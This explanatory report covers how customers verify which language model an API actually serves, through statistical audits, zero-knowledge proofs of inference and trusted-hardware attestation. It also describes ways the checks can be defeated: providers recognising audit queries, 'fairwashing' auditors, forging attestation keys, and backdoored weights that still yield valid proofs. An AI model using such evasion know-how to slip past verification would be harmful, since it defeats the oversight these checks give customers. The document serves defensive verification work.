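Studies also differ in what they count as a deviation. Bruckner counted two providers as deviating if they were farther apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. That cutoff is much lower than the typical distance between different models, although he describes exceeding it as a larger difference than two distinct models typically show. IRIS flagged nearly every pair of providers, which its inventors attribute to real differences in precision and low-level software. A customer who accepts those differences would regard most of the 14 alarms as false.

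### Fraud, faults and ordinary differences

Fraud means deliberately selling one model and serving another. A provider that misconfigures an endpoint can fail the same tests without intending to cheat. For example, Bruckner found 14 model-provider combinations that returned some reasoning text even though he had switched reasoning off. A provider may also run the right model at a lower precision, which is legitimate if it discloses this and arguably misleading if it charges for full precision.

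When a test rejects a model, the customer can use token counts to look for the cause. APIs usually report how many tokens a request contained, so a count that is always higher than the customer's own suggests a hidden system prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found extra tokens at five of the nine endpoints. One of them added 25 tokens, and all three tests rejected its model. The extra instructions may explain the rejections even if the provider did not substitute another model.

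A close match with a particular cheaper model is stronger evidence of substitution, as is failing the test more often at lower prices. Fang and colleagues tested seven reselling platforms that each offered Claude Opus 4.6 at a low and a higher price. Their test flagged the cheaper version on five platforms and the more expensive one on one. The resellers may have substituted another model to save money, or they may have used different prompts or settings for the two versions. The researchers did not determine the cause.

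An API can serve the model it advertises even if that model closely resembles another. Bruckner found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was as close to an open-weight Qwen model as two samples from a single model usually are to each other. This raises a question about the model's origin, but a customer who ordered Palmyra X5 may still have received it.

Passing an audit doesn't prove that an API serves the claimed model, because the provider may recognise the test and answer it differently from other requests. The result also applies only to the account and period that the customer tested.

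### Whose copy is the reference?

Each test compares the API with something the customer has to trust.

| Test | What the verifier needs | Works for proprietary models? |
|---|---|---|
| MET | repeated answers from a trusted copy or endpoint | yes |
| RUT | about 100 answers per prompt and the model's token rankings | usually not |
| API-TAIL | the weights | no |
| Bruckner's fingerprint | one-word answers from a trusted endpoint | yes |
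| IRIS | strings from a trusted endpoint and from possible substitutes | yes |
| RESF | the weights, to build the prompts | only with the owner's help |

If a model's weights are open, customers can run a reference copy themselves. They then don't have to trust the provider or the model owner's API, and a second auditor can repeat the test. Customers still need a reasonable list of the settings an honest provider might use.

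Comparing a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own API is a good way to check that the reseller serves the proprietary model it advertises. Wang, Zhao and colleagues used AgentProv to compare nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with OpenAI's own service, and all nine passed. But the comparison can't detect a cheaper version that the developer serves through both its own API and the reseller. A customer who has kept old answers can show that the developer's API has since changed, but not whether the change was a routine update or an undisclosed substitution.

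An outside auditor can reduce this dependence if the developer cooperates. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) let a trusted auditor examine each model before it goes into service. The auditor trains a small add-on that makes the model's reasoning summaries use certain words slightly more often, and keeps the list of words secret. To check which model wrote a published summary, the auditor counts those words in it. Customers have to trust the auditor as well, and the check covers only the summary, so a provider could produce the summary with the advertised model and the answer with a cheaper one.

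## Can a proof or trusted hardware verify a model without revealing it?

A customer who has no trustworthy reference copy needs evidence that comes with the answer. The provider can supply a cryptographic proof that particular weights produced the answer, or it can run the model on a protected processor that signs a statement about the program and weights it has loaded. Both methods can keep the weights secret from the customer, whereas recomputing an ordinary hash would require the customer to have the whole file.

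### From a commitment to a checked answer

A proof has to refer to a fixed set of weights, so the owner first publishes a *commitment*, a short value that binds the owner to those weights without revealing them. For example, the owner can hash the weights together with a secret random number, which stops outsiders from guessing the weights and checking the guess against the hash.

Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, describes a proof system for language models that works like this:

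1. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. The verifier sends a question, and the provider runs the model on it. The provider also commits to the values that each layer passes to the next.
3. The provider returns the answer with a set of proofs, which establish for every layer that the committed weights turn its input into its output.
4. The verifier checks every proof against the published commitment. It also checks that each layer starts from the values the previous layer produced, and that the last layer's output is the answer.

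Matching the layers prevents the provider from combining the first half of one run with the second half of another. The link to the commitment matters just as much, because without it the proof would show only that some weights produced the answer, which is also true of a cheaper model. One way to make this link is to recompute a hash of the weights inside the proof, but *Artemis* (2024) found that this made proving take 3.2 to 17.8 times as long as with no commitment. *Artemis* instead evaluates a polynomial built from the weights.

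### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Proofs are useful only if checking an answer costs much less than computing it. *Freivalds' test* shows that this is possible for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a large neural network. Let A be a layer's weights, B its inputs and C the output that the provider claims. To check that C = AB, the verifier draws a random vector r and compares

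A(Br) with Cr.

For n by n matrices, computing AB in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. The test multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 3n². With n = 4,096, that is about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion, or 1,365 times fewer.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the provider returns a matrix C with 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 2), A(Br) is (63, 143) and Cr is (63, 145), so the verifier detects the error. With r = (1, 0), the test would multiply the error by zero and miss it. Proof systems usually calculate modulo a large prime p, so numbers wrap around to zero when they reach p. If the verifier draws each entry of r at random from all p possible values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p. The provider must not know r before it sends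 C, or it could choose an error that the test would miss.

The test alone cannot verify a secret model, because the verifier needs both the weights A and the layer's inputs to compute A(Br). The test also does not cover the non-linear functions between the multiplications.

### How a proof can hide the weights

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the verifier that a statement is true and discloses nothing else. For example, the lender's network has weights w = (2, −1), and for an applicant x with an income of 1 and a debt of 1 it computes s = 2 − 1 = 1. The lender has committed to w and wants to prove that s = 1 without showing w. It uses a type of commitment that anyone can add and multiply, so the commitments to two lists of numbers combine into a commitment to their sum.

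1. The lender draws a random pair u = (5, 3), commits to it and sends the result of applying it to the applicant, 5 + 3 = 8.
2. The customer picks a random number, c = 4.
3. The lender sends z = u + c × w = (13, −1).
4. The customer applies z to the applicant and gets 13 − 1 = 12, which matches 8 + 4 × 1. The customer also checks that the commitments to u and w combine into a commitment to z.

The pair z does not reveal w, because for every possible w, some random u would have given the same z. To claim falsely that s = 2, the lender would have to send 4 instead of 8 in the first step, which works only if the customer then picks c = 4. If the customer picks c from p numbers, the lender's chance of guessing it correctly is 1/p.

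This toy proof contains one number for every weight, so it would be far too long for a language model. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) gives a more compact proof for multiplying an a × n matrix by an n × b matrix. The number of conditions to prove grows with a × n + n × b, although the multiplication takes a × n × b steps. The researchers used it to build a provable version of DeepSeek-V3. They also used a standard method to remove the need for the two parties to exchange messages. The provider computes the "random" challenge by hashing what it has already committed to, so it cannot choose the challenge freely, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

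### SafetyNets and networks that square their inputs

In *SafetyNets*, Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) presented what they believed was the first method for proving that an untrusted cloud had run a deep network correctly. The method uses the *sum-check protocol*, which lets a client verify a long sum without adding it up.

Suppose the server claims that 1 + 3a + 2ab, added up over all four combinations of a and b equal to 0 or 1, gives 12. The server first adds up over b only and sends the result, 2 + 8a. The client checks that the values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to 12. It then picks a random a, say 5, where 2 + 8a is 42, and asks the server to justify that number. The server sends 16 + 10b, and the client checks that the values at b = 0 and b = 1 add up to 42. Finally, the client picks a random b, say 7, where 16 + 10b is 86, and confirms that the original expression, 1 + 3a + 2ab, is also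 86 at a = 5 and b = 7.

If the server had claimed 13, it would have needed a different first formula, such as 2 + 9a. This formula matches the true one only at a = 0, so a randomly chosen value of a would almost certainly expose the error. A sum with a billion terms takes about 30 such rounds.

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, so the protocol can reduce a claim about a layer's output to one claim about the layer's weights and another about its inputs. Those inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the client repeats this step backwards through the layers until it reaches the input it sent. In SafetyNets, the client holds the weights and checks the claims about them itself. When the weights are secret, the provider must prove those claims against the commitment.

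The protocol handles only addition and multiplication. SafetyNets therefore squares numbers where an ordinary network would use ReLU, and it takes sums where an image network would often pick the largest value. A small digit classifier with these substitutions still reached 99.4% accuracy. For a small four-layer speech recogniser, the proof added 5% to the server's running time, and the client checked a batch of answers 8 to 82 times faster than it could have computed them. A wrong answer had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing the check.

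### From squares to language models

Later systems handle other functions with lookup tables. In NanoZK, a table lists a function's output for 65,536 inputs, and the provider proves that each input-output pair it used is a row in the table. This works for the exponentials and square roots in a language model but introduces a small rounding error.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) traces the development from SafetyNets through vCNN, which reduced the computation needed to prove convolutions, to ZKML, which produced the first complete zero-knowledge proof for the language model GPT-2. A later system, zkLLM, used a graphics processor to handle models with 13 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a proof for a model of that size took around 15 minutes. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) focuses on smaller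 models and presents a system that produces a proof for GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Two systems from November 2026 are much faster for the size of the models they handle. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of models with about 32 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which the company and its collaborators tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights.

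| System | Model | Tokens per proof | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoZK | GPT-2, 124 million weights | not stated | about 14 minutes (projected) | 83 KB | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB | no |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 | about 9 seconds, averaged over a batch | 18.8 MB | yes |

The NanoZK time is an extrapolation. Wang measured complete layers only up to a sixth of GPT-2's width, on an ordinary processor, and estimated the rest for a graphics processor. FlashProve averages about 111 tokens per second, but it handles requests in batches of 24, and a full batch takes nearly four minutes. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 16 billion of its weights for any one token, so the prover can skip the others.

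Checking a proof is slow but feasible on a personal computer. Checking a Sable proof for Qwen2.5-32B takes 19 seconds on one processor core, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports about 21 seconds for FlashProve on a single thread.

Generating a proof still takes much more computation than generating the answer. According to Help Net Security, FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as ordinary serving. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable, but his baseline is his own integer version of the model, so the two ranges are not directly comparable. At public prices, a 4,096-token Sable proof costs 6.4 cents.

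Proving times have fallen quickly. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Maverick. It also mentions Attestable, a company that claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model but has not published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results from one graphics processor.

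*Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs as a product, and concluded that the overhead of proving prevented their use at the scale of leading models. FlashProve has since shown that proofs are possible for a very large model, but a 72-fold overhead would still be too much for most commercial services if they had to prove every answer.

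### What exactly does the proof cover?

Floating-point rounding differs between machines, but a proof needs one exact result, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers.

The whole numbers must also stay small enough not to wrap around. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 becomes 2, so a dishonest provider could pass off 2 as the correct sum. Sable works modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, and a single step in a language model can produce a number above 500 million. Solberg therefore rules out wrapping by adding a proof to every step that the numbers stay within bounds.

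Converting the model changes its answers. On Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's integer version had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. If the disagreements were independent, about half of all replies would diverge from the original's within five tokens. A different word is often just as good. On two newer Qwen models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge exam and a set of school maths problems. For FlashProve, Solberg cites figures showing that it disagreed with the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text.

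The reference model in such a proof is therefore the integer version. The provider has to serve that version to customers, because text from the floating-point model would often fail the check. Benchmark results for the original model don't automatically apply to the integer version, so the owner should publish separate results for it.

Proofs also differ in how much of a reply they cover. A Sable proof covers every token, the decision to stop, and the random choice of tokens, which must follow from a seed the provider did not pick. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only the one token that follows a given text. An optional setting checks a whole reply, but more loosely. FlashProve does not check the random choice of tokens, and a provider could cut a reply short and still pass. Solberg's system competes with FlashProve, but Infobae's summary of Anthropic's own report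 also lists the restriction to non-random replies and the limit of 1,024 tokens.

### Proving only part of the work

A provider can reduce the computation needed by proving only a random sample of replies. At FlashProve's lower figure, proving one reply in a hundred would add about 72% to the graphics-processor time instead of multiplying it by 72. If a provider sends 10% of requests to a substitute model, for which it cannot produce valid proofs, a verifier who requests proofs for 44 random replies has less than a 1% chance of missing the substitution. The provider must not know in advance which replies the verifier will select, so *IMMACULATE* has auditors pose as ordinary customers.

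Proving only some of the layers is riskier. Wang ranks layers by how strongly changes to their weights affect the output. Checking the top half of GPT-2's layers covered 64.7% of the total sensitivity, compared with 54.3% for randomly chosen layers. But a provider that knows the ranking can alter the other half, so the ranking helps only if the verifier's choice stays secret. *Seal, Then Sample* avoids this problem by choosing sections at random, but it reports only one run on a 70-billion-weight model, so the method's speed at that size is uncertain.

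Anchuri and colleagues check even less. The provider commits to the value of every neuron. The verifier then picks a random output neuron and uses the reference weights to check that its value follows from the neurons feeding into it. The verifier repeats the check on a random one of those neurons, and so on back to the input. The provider's work takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The researchers first considered checking isolated neurons, but two models' values typically differed only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass.

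In the experiments, the path check caught every model whose behaviour was very different, but it would probably miss a small edit. If an attacker changes only the incoming weights of one neuron in a layer of 4,096 and submits the values the altered network actually computes, only the check on that neuron fails. A single random path has about a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that neuron. The check also reveals some values and weights to the verifier, so it is not zero-knowledge.

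Anchuri and colleagues also propose a method for customers who can ask two providers and assume that at least one is honest. If the answers differ, the providers repeatedly halve the calculation until they find the first step where they disagree, and the customer checks only that step. For a calculation with a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds.

### How a protected processor vouches for a model

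A protected processor can isolate a program's memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Engineers call this a *trusted execution environment*. *Attestation* is a signed statement from the hardware about which program and data it has loaded. A check on a model can work as follows:

1. The processor loads the serving program into isolated memory and hashes it. The program then loads the weights and hashes them too.
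2. The customer sends a fresh random number, so that the provider cannot replay an old statement.
3. The processor signs the two hashes and the random number with a key that only the chip holds.
4. The customer verifies the signature with the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with the values the owner has published.

To tie later answers to this statement, the program can create its own signing key in isolated memory and have the processor include the public half in the statement. The customer then accepts only answers signed with that key. The program also needs checking, because it could load the right weights and produce correct hashes but forward questions to another model. Publishing its source code lets outsiders rule this out without seeing the weights.

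An early system, *DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019), uses a protected area of the processor to let device makers control which neural networks their hardware runs. The maker retrains each approved network slightly so that one layer carries a fingerprint specific to the device. The protected area recovers the fingerprint with a secret calculation on that layer's weights. It does this when the network starts, when its memory changes and at regular intervals, and it stops the network if any bit of the fingerprint is wrong.

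DeepAttest checks a fingerprint embedded in some of the weights instead of hashing all of them. In the test networks, the layer with the fingerprint held 10% to 13% of the model, so changing a single weight in another layer would not alter the fingerprint. The system shuffles the weights in memory so that an attacker who overwrites blocks of memory is more likely to change fingerprinted weights. The result also stays on the device, so it does not give a cloud customer the signed statement they need from a remote machine.

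DeepAttest kept most of the work outside the protected area because the protected processors of the time were slow and had little memory. One common type had 128 megabytes of protected memory, too little to hold ResNet-101, a 189-megabyte image classifier. *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design*, a later summary by Chen, Fu and colleagues, reports that running a whole network in the protected area took about 12 times as long as running it normally. DeepAttest added only 0.7% to the running time of one image classifier and 1.9% to that of another.

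Slalom, a system that Chen and colleagues use for comparison, combines protected hardware with Freivalds' test. The protected processor computes the non-linear functions, sends the large multiplications to a faster unprotected processor and uses the test to check the results. Slalom took 1.72 times as long as normal, and most of the work happened outside the protected area.

### Protected graphics processors

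Newer graphics processors can themselves run in a protected mode, so the whole language model can stay inside the protected hardware. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads on one machine with and without protection. Protection reduced a language model's output by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software and by 30% to 40% with standard software.

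Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown mainly to a slight delay in each operation that the main processor starts on the graphics processor, and to the time taken to encrypt traffic between several graphics processors. The first delay matters less when the machine handles many requests together, and the calculations themselves run at full speed. In earlier measurements on Nvidia's previous generation, cited in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), moving data between the two kinds of processor was also an important cause of slowdown. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so an independent measurement of the 1% to 3% slowdown would be useful.

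Even at 40%, the overhead of attestation is far lower than that of proving every answer. Attestation also works with the ordinary floating-point model, so the owner doesn't have to convert the model to whole numbers.

### What physical attacks mean for trust

A chip's signed statement is reliable only if its signing key stays secret. Researchers have published attacks in which someone with physical access to protected hardware extracts its secrets or interferes with its operation. An attacker who obtains the signing key can sign a statement about weights that the chip never loaded, and the customer cannot detect the forgery because the signature is valid.

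Chen and colleagues acknowledge similar problems for DeepAttest. An attacker who learns the secret fingerprint through a side channel could forge it, and one who controls the clock in the protected area could change how often the check runs.

The cloud provider, which the customer distrusts, has the best opportunity to attack the hardware because it owns the machines and decides who can open them. Attestation is therefore more reliable when the attacker is a hacker who breaks in over the network, or a reseller who rents machines in someone else's data centre, than when it is a provider willing to tamper with its own chips. The chip maker can revoke a stolen key, but only after somebody discovers the theft. Customers can reduce the risk by accepting attestations only from known chips in data centres that an independent party inspects.

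Physical access to the machine that makes cryptographic proofs does not help a provider forge one. An attacker might steal the weights from that machine, but a proof of a false statement would still fail verification.

### Trusting mathematics or a manufacturer

| | Cryptographic proof | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Whom or what the verifier trusts | the mathematics, the checking software and whoever made the commitment | the chip maker, the serving program and the physical security of the machine |
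| Extra cost | tens of times the normal computing time | about 1–3% of output if well configured |
| Version of the model | whole numbers in Sable and FlashProve | the ordinary one |
| Can the provider read the question? | yes, in NanoZK | not necessarily |

Software can contain mistakes even when the mathematics behind a proof is sound. Anthropic's team therefore used Lean, a program for checking mathematical arguments, to verify FlashProve's protocol and to write a slow reference version of the verifier. The fast verifier agreed with the reference version on every test proof. But Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system.

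The commitment must also match the advertised model. If the weights are open, anyone can check this by recomputing Sable's commitment from the published files. If the weights are secret, the proof still shows that the committed model produced the answer, but users have to trust the owner that it is the advertised model. An owner who commits to a cheaper model can keep producing valid proofs for it. The published hashes in an attestation have the same weakness.

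Neither method shows that the weights are good. A network with a backdoor can still produce a valid proof, and Ghodsi and colleagues point out that SafetyNets cannot catch mistakes that the model makes. However, proofs can show customers that they are using the model an auditor tested, if the auditor demands proofs during testing and customers later receive proofs against the same commitment. This would stop a provider from showing auditors an unbiased model and serving customers a biased one, which Anchuri and colleagues call "fairwashing". An API audit cannot rule this out if the provider recognises the auditor.

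### What remains visible

Some proofs verify a model without hiding it. Each of Sable's proofs discloses a few combinations of the model's weights and internal values, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose a secret model. He therefore recommends the current version only for open-weight models.

FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment supports at most 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, after which the provider has to spend about another 39 minutes making a new commitment. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that removes this limit by using new random numbers in each proof to mask every value that depends on the weights. The design needs 32 to 64 bytes of storage per weight, which would be about 13 to 26 terabytes for a model as large as Maverick.

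A proof does not hide everything about the model. FlashProve discloses the architecture, and according to Infobae, Anthropic has warned that the time taken to make a proof might reveal something about the weights. NanoZK can hide a user's question from an outside auditor, but the provider still reads it. Trusted hardware can hide both the question and the weights from the machine's operator, as long as nobody breaks its protection. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents this approach as a way to secure both model weights and users' data.

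The model's answers also reveal information about it, no matter how well the proof hides the weights. In the lender's proof, z revealed nothing about w, but the customer can work out from the proven result s = 1 that the two weights add up to 1.
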